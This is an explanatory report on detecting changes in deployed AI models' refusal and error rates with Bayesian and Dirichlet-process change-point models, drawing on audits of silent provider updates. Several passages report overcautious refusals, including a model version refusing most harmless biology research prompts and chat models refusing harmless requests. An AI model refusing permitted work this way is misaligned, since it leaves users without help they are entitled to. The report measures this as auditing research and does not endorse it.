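# Detecting shifts in the error and refusal rates of deployed AI models with Dirichlet-process change-point models

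## What the method does and the statistics behind it

A change-point model describes a series that follows one pattern for a while and then switches to another at an unknown time. Statisticians have fitted such models to yearly counts of mining disasters, economic growth and radon readings. Here, the series is a daily count of refusals or errors from a deployed AI model, which a company runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet. The company can alter or replace the model without telling anyone. Outsiders see only the model's answers, but these can be enough to detect a change. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) found shifts in what OpenAI's models refuse that the company had not announced.

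An auditor can send a model the same questions every day and count the refusals to find out whether the refusal rate has changed, how many times, and on which days. The counts vary by chance even when the rate is constant, so the auditor needs a way to tell a change in the rate from random variation.

Suppose an auditor sends a model the same 200 prompts, or probes, every day for 60 days. The model refuses 5% of them for the first 30 days and 8% from day 31. The series has two regimes (stretches of time with a constant rate) and one change point between them. The auditor doesn't know the rates or whether they changed, and sees only the daily counts. These average about 10 refusals in the first 30 days and about 16 in the last 30, but they vary a good deal, mostly between 4 and 16 at first and between 8 and 24 later. A day with 13 refusals could easily belong to either period. In a second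 version of the example, the rate climbs in a straight line from 5% to 8% over the 60 days, so there is no change point to find.

### One rate or two

If each of $n$ probes has the same probability $\theta$ of drawing a refusal, independently of the others, the number of refusals $y$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(y \mid \theta) = \binom{n}{y}\,\theta^{y}(1-\theta)^{n-y}$$

The probability of exactly 10 refusals in 200 probes is about 12.8% if the refusal rate is 5% and about 3.2% if it is 8%, so one such day favours the lower rate by a factor of about four. These probabilities are approximate because some prompts on a fixed list draw refusals far more often than others.

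The auditor does not know $\theta$, so a Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$. A Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, is the convenient choice because it is easy to update. After $Y$ refusals in $N$ probes, a Beta($a,b$) prior becomes a Beta($a+Y,\,b+N-Y$) posterior. Setting $a=b=1$ gives a flat prior, which makes every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. With 300 refusals in the 6,000 probes of the first month, the flat prior becomes Beta(301, 5701), which puts the rate between about 4.5% and 5.6% with 95% probability.

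To compare different ways of cutting up the series, the auditor needs the probability of a whole segment's counts without committing to any particular rate. Averaging the binomial probabilities over the prior gives this number, the segment's marginal likelihood:

$$m = \left[\prod_t \binom{n_t}{y_t}\right]\frac{B(a+Y,\;b+N-Y)}{B(a,b)}$$

Here $B$ is the Beta function, and $Y$ and $N$ are the segment's totals. The binomial coefficients are the same however the series is divided, so they cancel when we compare divisions, and the comparison depends on the data only through the segment totals.

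The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the same data. For two segments with separate rates against one segment with a shared rate, it comes to

$$\mathrm{BF} = \frac{B(a+Y_1,\,b+N_1-Y_1)\;B(a+Y_2,\,b+N_2-Y_2)}{B(a,b)\;B(a+Y_1+Y_2,\;b+N_1+N_2-Y_1-Y_2)}$$

According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), Harold Jeffreys worked out this comparison in 1935 as a test of two proportions with flat priors. The table below shows the formula's results for the running example, with every count set to its average and the date of the change treated as known. The last column gives the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, measured in nats.

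| Days on each side | Refusals before | Refusals after | Bayes factor | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 200 | 16 of 200 | 0.13 | −2.1 |
| 7 | 70 of 1,400 | 112 of 1,400 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 14 | 140 of 2,800 | 224 of 2,800 | 560 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 300 of 6,000 | 480 of 6,000 | 59 million | 17.9 |

In the first row, the jump from 10 to 16 is evidence *against* a change, by about eight to one. A model with two free rates spreads its probability over every possible pair of rates, most of them nowhere near 5% and 8%, so it assigns less to any one outcome. Two days of data are too little to offset this, but two months are far more than enough.

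In practice the auditor does not know the date of the change. With equal prior weight on each of the 59 places where a single change could fall, the Bayes factor drops from 59 million to about 1.6 million, or 14.3 nats, which is still overwhelming evidence of a change. By the same calculation, day 30 has about a 61% probability of being the last day before the change, and days 29 to 31 together have about 90%. Real counts scatter around their averages, so the most probable day in a real series could be somewhat earlier or later.

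The prior is convenient but questionable. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (2021) reanalysed 39 tests from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found that two popular Bayesian tests of equal proportions sometimes give starkly different results. The paper argues against independent Beta priors as a default because the two proportions are almost always related. A chatbot's refusal rates before and after an update are surely related too. If it refused 5% of prompts last week, 8% this week is far more believable than 80%.

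The choice of prior matters more when there is less data. Replacing the flat prior with a Beta(1, 19), whose mean is 5%, raises the 30-day figure from 17.9 to 19.6 nats, which wouldn't change anyone's decision. With only a week of data on each side, the same replacement raises the Bayes factor from 4 to about 24. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the quality of language models from user ratings, describes a system that raises an alert when a Bayes factor of this kind exceeds 10. In the one-week case, that rule would trigger an alert under the Beta(1, 19) prior but not under the flat one.

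### Leaving the number of regimes open

So far the choice has been between no change and one, but a provider might update a model four times in two months, or release an update and then withdraw it. Suppose the rate is 5% for 20 days, 8% for 20 days and then 5% again. A change-point model limited to one change has to combine two of these periods, and it estimates a rate of about 6.5% over 40 days, a rate the deployed model never had. A change-point model required to place three changes will place any beyond the real shifts at random fluctuations.

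The most widely used Bayesian change-point model, which Chib published in 1998, requires the user to fix the number of change points in advance. Users usually get around this by fitting the model with several different numbers and comparing the fits by their Bayes factors. Ko, Chong and Ghosh (2015), in *Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Multiple Change-point Model*, tried this on simulated data with one true change, and in one of the two variants the Bayes factors slightly favoured two changes. The procedure also selects a single number, and later calculations ignore the uncertainty about it. The auditor can't check every possible arrangement of change points either, because there are too many. Sixty days allow 59 placements of one change point, 1,711 of two and 32,509 of three, and with no limit on the number there are $2^{59}$ arrangements, more than 500 million billion.

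One solution is to put a prior directly on the number of change points, as *Simulation-based Bayesian analysis for multiple changepoints* (2010) describes. Another is to use the Dirichlet process, a prior over discrete distributions with infinitely many possible values, of which any finite data set uses only some. Here the values are refusal rates, so a single draw from the process is an infinite list of rates with weights that add up to 1.

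A Dirichlet process has a base distribution $H$, from which the rates are drawn (the Beta prior above will do), and a positive concentration parameter $\beta$. A random distribution $G$ follows this process if, for every division of the range from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals $A_1,\dots,A_K$, the weights $G$ gives to those intervals have a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\beta H(A_1),\dots,\beta H(A_K)$. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two shares. The weight of an interval $A$ has mean $H(A)$ and variance $H(A)(1-H(A))/(\beta+1)$. $G$ stays close to $H$ when $\beta$ is large and puts nearly all its weight on a few rates when $\beta$ is small.

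The definition does not show how to produce such a distribution. A construction called stick-breaking does, and Mastrantonio (2018), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian change-point model based on the Dirichlet process*, builds a change-point model on it. Start with a stick of length 1. Draw a fraction $\pi_1$ from a Beta($1,\beta$) distribution, break off that share of the stick, and label the piece with a rate drawn from $H$. Then break a fraction $\pi_2$ off what remains, label it with a new rate, and carry on forever. The length of piece $k$ is its weight:

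$$\tau_k = \pi_k\prod_{l=1}^{k-1}(1-\pi_l), \qquad \pi_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1,\beta)$$

On average, each break removes $1/(1+\beta)$ of the remaining stick. With $\beta = 0.25$, the first three pieces average 0.80, 0.16 and 0.03 of the original stick, so two rates account for nearly all of it. With $\beta = 4$, they average 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13, and many rates have a substantial share.

A second description of the same process leaves out the weights and specifies only which observations share a rate. Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, explain it with the traditional image of a restaurant with infinitely many tables, where newcomers are more likely to sit at crowded tables. Observation number $n$ joins an existing group of size $m_k$ with probability $m_k/(n-1+\beta)$ and starts a new group with probability $\beta/(n-1+\beta)$. Suppose the first nine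 days of a series fall into two groups, six days at one rate and three at another, and $\beta = 1$. Before its count is known, day 10 has a 60% chance of joining the larger group, a 30% chance of joining the smaller and a 10% chance of starting a third. With $\beta = 5$, those chances become 43%, 21% and 36%.

A new observation is more likely to join a large group than a small one, and new groups become rarer as the data accumulate. The expected number of groups grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. For $\beta = 1$, it is 4.7 after 60 days and 7.0 after 600. The observed counts then raise or lower this estimate, and the analysis gives a probability for each possible number of groups.

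This rule suits time series poorly because, as Gershman and Blei show, the probability of a grouping does not depend on the order in which the observations arrive. Days 3, 17 and 44 could form one group and their neighbours another, which would not help to date an update. Change-point versions therefore allow only two options, staying in the current regime or starting a new one. In Mastrantonio's version, the probability of leaving a regime after $d$ days is $\beta/(d+\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 9% after the first day and 0.3% after the thirtieth. Just as the original rule favours large groups, this version makes a regime less likely to end the longer it has lasted. Whether real AI services behave this way is an open question.

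This flexibility also carries a known risk. *Objective Bayesian Analysis for Change Point Problems* (2017) cites a 1997 result by Petrone and Raftery that a Dirichlet-process prior can strongly affect the inference, and may lead to wrong conclusions, when the series has a single change point, as the running example does.

### Looking back and watching live

All the calculations above assume that the full 60 days of data are already available. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) calls this the offline setting, in which the analyst has the whole series and estimates how many changes it contains and where they lie. In the online setting, observations arrive one at a time, and after each one the analyst must decide whether a change has already happened. The models of Ko and colleagues and of Mastrantonio are offline. For the online setting, Adams and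 MacKay (2007) introduced a method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* that uses each new observation to update the probabilities of how long the current regime has lasted.

Live detection is harder, mainly because there is little data from the new regime. On day 33 of the example, the auditor has 30 days of data at the old rate and three at the new one. Even if the auditor knows the date of the change, the Bayes factor is only about 2, assuming average counts and a flat prior. By day 37 it is about 140. An auditor analyzing the full series on day 60 already has the later days, which help to classify the earlier ones.

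Retrospective analyses and live detectors are also judged differently. A retrospective analysis is good if it finds the right changes at about the right dates. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) gives two standard measures for a live detector, the average time between false alarms and the average delay between a true change and its detection. Improving one worsens the other. Each daily test also adds another chance of a false alarm, so a threshold that is safe for a single test at the end is too loose for daily use.

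### The evidence for using it on AI models

A search in December 2026 found no published study that applies a Dirichlet-process change-point model to the error or refusal rate of a deployed AI model. The closest support comes from Xie (2026), who argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* for change-point alarms on refusal behaviour, among other properties, but does not test any on data. The case for the method therefore has to rest on related work.

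Ko and colleagues simulated series of 150 values whose mean jumps from 1 to 3 after the fiftieth, with a variance of 3. If every value equaled its expected value, the log-likelihood would be 22.2 nats higher with the best pair of means than with the best single mean. The corresponding figure for the refusal rates in the running example is 22.4, so the two problems are about equally hard. Their model found exactly one change in more than 99% of 1,000 repeated runs. However, Mastrantonio reports errors in their algorithm, which found only one regime every time Mastrantonio ran it on other simulated series with seven regimes each. Mastrantonio's own model was tested on two kinds of series and found all seven regimes in 96 of 100 series of the easier kind. None of these simulations used daily counts of refusals.

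Related detectors have had mixed results in tests on language models. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) replayed recorded data to test a CUSUM, a detector that adds up the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The detector monitored companies that serve the same models for drops in accuracy. In the paper's analysis, the detection delay is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6.5% would take roughly four times as long to catch as a rise to 8%.

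*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports far weaker results for CUSUM and several other standard detectors in finding declines within long conversations. In one of its studies, the best configuration caught 6.7% of the changes. Answer quality there began to fall at the first turn, so there was no stable period to compare with. An auditor who starts counting during a slow decline would have the same problem, while one with 30 stable days on record is much better placed.

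In AI, the method most similar to this one is the Bayes-factor alert in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, but that paper leaves testing the alerts to future work. *Bagel* (2026) ran a Bayesian online change-point method on request times and answer lengths from a language-model service, but the data included no independent record of when anything had changed.

Other studies provide evidence that deployed models change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 commercial access points to language models for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, using the probabilities that the models assign to possible next words. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) monitored 131 such access points with prompts chosen so that even a tiny change to the model would show in a single word of output. Both methods are sensitive to changes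 that may not affect the refusal rate, so an auditor cannot use their counts to determine how often or how far that rate moves.

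## Documented changes in the behaviour of deployed models

Users cannot tell from a model's name whether its behaviour has stayed the same. Many providers offer an alias, a general name that points to whichever version they currently recommend. DeepSeek has offered one called deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it more than once. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that only two of the nine providers it covers publish a central list of which dated version each alias stands for. A provider can also change behaviour without changing the model, by altering the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), a safety filter, or the rules for assigning requests to servers.

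Such changes can appear in an auditor's daily counts in four ways. All requests may move to the new behaviour at once and stay there. A provider may reverse such a step after days or weeks. Several changes may overlap, each with its own start and end. A change may also reach a growing share of requests, so the average rate climbs even though each request meets either the old behaviour or the new one. Only this gradual spread conflicts with the change-point model's assumption that the rate is constant between change points.

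Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to the problem in 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several months apart. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) credit the study with finding shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. The study is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI had openly labelled the versions as different, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out, and because comparing two dates cannot distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

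### A single step

Anthropic's Claude Opus showed an unusually clear step in its refusal rate between versions 4.6 and 4.7. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested versions 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on the same 141 biology prompts, with five trials per prompt. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 differed in whether they refused in only six of about 700 matched trials, three in each direction. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had mostly answered, and no prompt moved the other way. On harmless research prompts, the refusal rate rose from 32.9% to 76.6%.

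An auditor sending these prompts every day to an alias that moved through all three versions would have seen only one change point across the two updates. A constant rate on each side of it would describe the data well, and a step this large can be detected without elaborate statistics. But a monitor that used only prompts with some potential for misuse would have recorded no change, because the refusal rate on those had already reached 100%.

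### Steps that overlap or go back

Refusal rates can also fall again. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tracked how often a chat model in production refused harmless requests across 15 versions. On internal traffic, the refusal rate peaked above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions and settled at around 20% by the fifteenth. On user traffic, it fell from over 20% to under 5%, with temporary increases. Each version was a retrained model, so there was no reason to expect the rate to return exactly to an earlier value. There is reason to expect this after a rollback, because the provider restores the old system.

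Anthropic reversed three changes to Claude Code, its programming tool, in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates. On March 4 the company shortened waits by lowering the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering. It restored the old setting on April 7 after complaints. On March 26 it released a change meant to discard old reasoning, once, from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug discarded it on every later turn as well, until Anthropic fixed it on April 10. On April 16 the company instructed the model to keep its final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. It withdrew the instruction on April 20, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Laid end to end, the three changes divide the spring into seven regimes:

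| Dates in 2026 | Days | Changes in force |
|---|---|---|
| Until March 3 | – | None |
| March 4 to 25 | 22 | Lower effort |
| March 26 to April 6 | 12 | Lower effort and session bug |
| April 7 to 9 | 3 | Session bug |
| April 10 to 15 | 6 | None |
| April 16 to 19 | 4 | Length limits |
| From April 20 | – | None |

A piecewise-constant rate suits this record if each change reached all users on its date. Three of the regimes had no active fault, so their rates should be equal unless something else changed. But Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, and its default effort is now higher than the other models'. An auditor who tested Claude Code's default settings might therefore not have seen the rate return to its old level.

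The result would also have depended on how the probes reached the model. Anthropic found no effect on its API, the interface other companies' programs use to send requests, so an auditor using the API would have detected no change. Single-question probes sent through Claude Code would not have triggered the session bug, which occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and would have shown four change points instead of six.

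Nothing in Anthropic's account concerns refusals. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, so these changes were most likely to show up in the error rate on long tasks with checkable answers. Even there, the shortest regimes would have been hard to detect. The length limits, for example, lasted four days. If they had raised the error rate from 5% to 8%, an auditor running 200 probes a day would have obtained a Bayes factor of only about 7 in favour of a change, even with 30 earlier days on record and a known start date.

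Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

### A change that reaches more and more requests

Constant rates fit an earlier incident at Anthropic less well. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status report written during the incident, dates the first bug from August 5 to September 4. The bug affected a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and its impact grew from August 29. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), it sent requests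 to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31.

The other two bugs overlapped with the routing bug. A faulty server setting corrupted some Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 output from August 25 to 28, and some Sonnet 4 output from August 25 to September 2. A compiler error affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Monitoring data for Sonnet 4 would therefore have reflected a routing problem that changed in size and, for nine days, a second fault as well.

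If a share $w$ of requests meets a new rate $\theta_1$ and the rest stay at the old rate $\theta_0$, the auditor observes the average

$$r = (1-w)\,\theta_0 + w\,\theta_1$$

With the rates of the running example and $w = 0.16$, the observed rate is 5.48%, or about one extra refusal in 200 probes. For the average to reach 8%, the affected requests would need a refusal rate of almost 24%. Detection delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the shift, so a rise to 5.48% would take about 40 times as long to detect as a rise to 8%. The 16% share of affected requests was from the worst hour, so the daily average share may have been lower.

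While $w$ stays fixed, the average rate is constant and a change-point model applies. From August 29 the share $w$ was changing, so the model would have had to approximate a slope with steps. The binomial distribution is also doubtful here, because if a service tends to send one customer's requests to the same servers, an auditor with a single account may see all of the change or none of it. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) lists Anthropic's own API and the cloud services of Amazon and Google as the routes by which customers reach Claude, and a fault need not affect all three equally.

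According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the symptoms were odd characters, broken code and lower-quality answers, and again not refusals. A judge (the classifier or language model that labels each response) could count the first two as errors. The lower-quality answers would affect the error rate only on questions with a known solution, and perhaps not even there. Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2025), explains that its evaluations missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". An error rate that counts only wrong final answers can therefore stay level while the model makes more mistakes before reaching its answers.

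The incident could serve as a test case for detectors because Anthropic published dates for it, though it later revised them. On September 9 it listed two bugs, the second of which ran from August 26 to September 5 and affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the affected models, and on September 17 it published an account with three bugs and different dates. Anyone scoring a detector against this record should allow an error of several days.

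After the 2026 incident, Anthropic promised to gradually roll out any change that could reduce its models' intelligence, so that it could catch problems earlier. This would protect users, but outside auditors may then see gradual changes in error and refusal rates more often than before, in place of abrupt ones.

### Refusals counted over months

AI Watchman, a monitoring system built by Dai and colleagues, produces the data closest to what a change-point model of refusals needs. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and asked each language model to repeat every page. They counted a response as a refusal if it was an explicit error message or contained one of a list of phrases such as "I can't repeat". They ran the pages through the language models about every two weeks, and through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text, about weekly.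 A complete run has 3,774 entries, apparently because some pages belong to several issues. The table gives a selection of the runs.

| System | Date | Refused or flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation endpoint | July 21, 2024 | 12 of 3,774 | 0.32% |
| Moderation endpoint | June 27, 2025 | 90 of 3,774 | 2.38% |
| Moderation endpoint | September 1, 2025 | 90 of 3,774 | 2.38% |
| GPT-4.1 | August 18, 2025 | 95 of 2,650 | 3.58% |
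| GPT-4.1 | August 26, 2025 | 183 of 3,774 | 4.85% |
| GPT-4.1 | September 1, 2025 | 194 of 3,774 | 5.14% |
| DeepSeek, English | June 30, 2025 | 98 of 3,774 | 2.60% |
| DeepSeek, English | August 14, 2025 | 96 of 3,774 | 2.54% |
| DeepSeek, English | August 29, 2025 | 69 of 1,480 | 4.66% |

The moderation endpoint is a clear example of a piecewise-constant rate. The first row comes from an older version of the filter, and all nine complete runs of the newer version flagged either 89 or 90 entries. This is much steadier than the binomial distribution predicts, which at a rate of 2.38% is a variation of about nine in either direction from run to run. DeepSeek's five complete runs in English were nearly as steady, at 94 to 98. The binomial model overstates the noise because the same pages on a fixed list draw the same response almost every time.

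DeepSeek's apparent jump to a refusal rate of 4.66% is probably an artefact of an incomplete last run. That run covered only 1,480 entries and contained 69 refusals, fewer than any complete run. If it included most of the pages that DeepSeek always refuses, the rate could have risen without any change in the model's behaviour. A change-point detector given these percentages would still have reported a step.

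GPT-4.1's rise from 3.58% to 5.14% has the same weakness, because its first run was incomplete too. Even ignoring that, the two counts give a Bayes factor of about 1.1 with flat priors, which is no evidence either way. The counts from the two complete runs favour a constant rate by about 67 to one. A page-by-page comparison could be more sensitive, because it would control for differences between pages.

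Dai and colleagues infer unannounced changes from shifts in refusal rates on single topics. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between August 18 and September 1, and GPT-5's on abortion rose from zero to 20% in early September. Each topic has about ten pages, so GPT-4.1 refused roughly four more pages and GPT-5 roughly two. Two refusals in ten pages followed by six in ten give a Bayes factor of only 2.3 in favour of a change, before correcting for the fact that this topic stood out among 421. Four extra refusals also raise the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so an auditor who tracks only that rate would miss a policy change confined to one topic.

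To check the increase in refusals about abortion, they sent GPT-4.1 several pages another 100 times each. The model explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, but never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. The reruns give good estimates of the refusal rates after the increase, but nobody had done similar reruns before it. With a single response per page, a page that the model refuses three times out of four can easily be recorded as one it answers.

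GPT-5 often summarised or shortened a text instead of refusing outright, and the phrase list did not count this as a refusal. The average refusal rate fell from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5, but part of this fall may reflect the judge's definition of a refusal.

Smaller samples can mislead more. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim, and GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs and later in 3 of 20. The paper describes this as a decay in the model's tendency to refuse, but with flat priors the Bayes factor for a change is about 0.6, which slightly favours no change. The paper has much firmer evidence that refusals differed between the web and the API. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web, while the same version gave a score without refusing through the API. An auditor who switched routes partway through a series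 would create a change point.

### Changes in the output that may not affect refusals

Most audits of deployed models look for any change in the output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes the cheapest method, which costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint (an address at which a provider serves a model) at GPT-4.1's prices. Every hour, the researchers sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens (word fragments) of the model's reply. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24. They counted a difference as a change only if it exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average difference.

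The 37 suspected changes involved 29 of the 189 endpoints and seven of the ten providers. The overall rate was 0.86 per endpoint per year, ranging from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks. No provider confirmed any specific change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

In controlled tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training) on one example, which would hardly alter how often a model refuses. One suspected change on the provider Chutes altered the tokens but not the probabilities attached to them, probably because of a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens. There is no reason to expect that to affect refusals.

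The tracking found no change on any of 19 OpenAI endpoints, even though the researchers were recording GPT-4.1's probabilities in August 2025, when Dai and colleagues saw its refusals on Israel increase. Either that increase was partly chance, or OpenAI changed something that affects particular topics but not the response to the letter "x", perhaps a filter on certain subjects.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method for endpoints that do not return token probabilities. The researchers looked for border inputs, which are short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. The researchers searched 131 endpoints for these prompts. Their continuous monitoring covered an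 earlier selection of 53 endpoints for 23 days, with up to five prompts per endpoint and three responses to each prompt per day.

Eight of the 53 endpoints changed, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year if each changed once. That is nearly three times the frequency in the other study, although the two studies monitored different endpoints at different times. One of the changes was a redirection from a Mistral model to a newer and larger one, which the provider, Together AI, had announced in its public changelog. Replacing the whole model could well affect refusals, but the researchers did not measure them.

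Leshin and colleagues sample behaviour more broadly, with a system that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours, converts the answers into numerical vectors and tests whether their distribution differs from a baseline. The system adds up the evidence over time, and after declaring a change it adopts the latest sample as the new baseline. In controlled tests, it needed only one sample after the change to detect a new model, a new version, different serving software or reduced numerical precision. It needed 18 hourly samples to detect a reduction in temperature, the setting for randomness, from 0.7 to 0.6.

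On live services, the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Such a switch can alter the wording of answers without making refusals more common. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every new sample of the Kimi K2 model in November 2025 differed enough from the last baseline to count as a change, while the endpoint run by the model's creator, Moonshot, stayed stable. A piecewise-constant description of DeepInfra's output would need a new regime every few hours. Its refusal rate could still have been steady, since the answers may have differed in ways unrelated to refusal.

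None of these studies can establish how common gradual changes are, because their detection rules are better at finding abrupt ones. The probability tracking compares neighbouring 24-hour windows, so a change spread over several weeks has little effect on any one comparison. The border-input study counted a change only if the output stayed on one side of a threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least as long. That rule would exclude a change that a provider reversed within three days, as well as an endpoint whose output kept switching as its requests reached different servers.

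## Collecting error and refusal counts over time

An auditor can count errors and refusals in a model's answers to a fixed set of probes or to live traffic, the requests that real users send. The model's provider and companies that build products on the model can log live traffic. Outsiders rarely can, so they usually depend on probes.

With a fixed set of questions, a lasting change in the rate must come from the model, the software around it or the judge. Dai and colleagues pinned each Wikipedia page to a single revision so that later edits could not alter their prompts. A fixed set also makes errors easier to count, because the auditor can choose questions with known answers. But 200 prompts cover very little of what people ask, and changes that affect only other topics will not alter the count.

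Some prompts are also more useful than others. If an update shifts the log-odds of refusal by the same small amount for every prompt, the evidence from one response is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the prompt's refusal probability. This is 0.25 for a prompt the model refuses half the time and 0.0475 for one it refuses 5% of the time, so the borderline prompt is about five times as informative. However, a prompt that is borderline for one model may not be for its successor. Leshin and colleagues make this point about border inputs, which an auditor may have to search for again after each change, and instead send the same general prompts to every model.

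Live traffic covers everything users ask, but the mix of requests changes over time. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that one category grew from 34% of conversations in January 2025 to 60% in June in the Australian part of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If a model refused 10% of requests in that category and 2% of all others, this shift would have raised its overall refusal rate from 4.7% to 6.8% with no change to the model.

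Automated requests can cause similar jumps. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports large increases after September 2024 in WildChat conversations that share their first 500 characters with many others, such as a template asking for the text in a recipe to be translated into French. The mix of topics can also differ between model versions. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that programming's share of conversations was 52% smaller with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, while health's was 33% larger. If refusals rose when users moved to the newer model, an analyst could not tell from live counts alone whether the model or the questions caused the rise.

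### Why fixed prompts give steadier counts

The binomial distribution assumes that every probe has the same refusal probability. If probe $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, with mean $\bar p$, and the responses are independent, the variance of the daily count is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = n\bar p(1-\bar p) - D$$

Here $D$ is the sum of the squared deviations of the individual probabilities from their mean. The first term is the binomial variance, and subtracting $D$ can only reduce it. In *The Poisson binomial distribution*, Tang and Tang (2019) credit Hoeffding with the general result that the binomial is the most spread out of all such distributions with a given mean.

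Suppose that the model always refuses 5 of the 200 probes, refuses another 10 half the time and never refuses the other 185. The average is still 10 refusals a day. The binomial variance is 9.5, and subtracting the sum of the squared deviations, 7.0, leaves a true variance of 2.5. The daily count therefore has a standard deviation of 1.6, rather than the binomial model's 3.1. A jump from 10 to 16 refusals is almost four true standard deviations, but less than two under the binomial model. With a fixed list of probes, a detector that uses the binomial model is therefore more likely to miss a small shift than to raise a false alarm.

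Real prompts divide roughly like this. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at various temperatures. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the prompts received the same label all 20 times.

A rough correction is to measure the ratio of observed to binomial variance on stable days, here 0.26, and divide differences in log-likelihood by it. Thirty stable days give an estimate accurate only to within about a quarter of the ratio's value, so the auditor should not rely on it too heavily. Some software also does not allow estimates below 1. Menssen and Rathjens (2025) impose such a floor in *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints* because they study results such as tumour counts in laboratory rats, where unusually steady counts make no biological sense, whereas such counts are normal for a fixed list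 of prompts.

### Why live traffic gives noisier counts

Now suppose that a model refuses 23% of medical requests and 3% of all others. Medical requests make up 5% of the traffic on half of the days and 15% on the rest, so the daily refusal rate is either 4% or 6%. If $v$ is the variance of the daily rate, here 0.0001, the count has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = n\bar p(1-\bar p) + n(n-1)v$$

With a sample of 200 requests a day, the standard deviation rises only from 3.1 to 3.7. With 10,000 requests a day, it rises from 22 to 102, because the extra variance grows with the square of the sample size. Two neighbouring days could then have 400 and 600 refusals, and the binomial model with flat priors would give a Bayes factor of about 12 million in favour of a change, so a change-point model with this likelihood would constantly open new regimes.

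Other fields have the same problem. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes the work of Laney, who warned that binomial limits are too narrow for very large samples and flag too many points. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compared 41 hospitals. Several stood out at first, but only two did once the analysis allowed for extra variation.

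The usual remedy is the beta-binomial distribution, which draws a new rate each day from a Beta distribution around the regime's mean rate $\mu$:

$$P(y \mid \mu,\phi) = \binom{n}{y}\frac{B(\phi\mu+y,\;\phi(1-\mu)+n-y)}{B(\phi\mu,\;\phi(1-\mu))}$$

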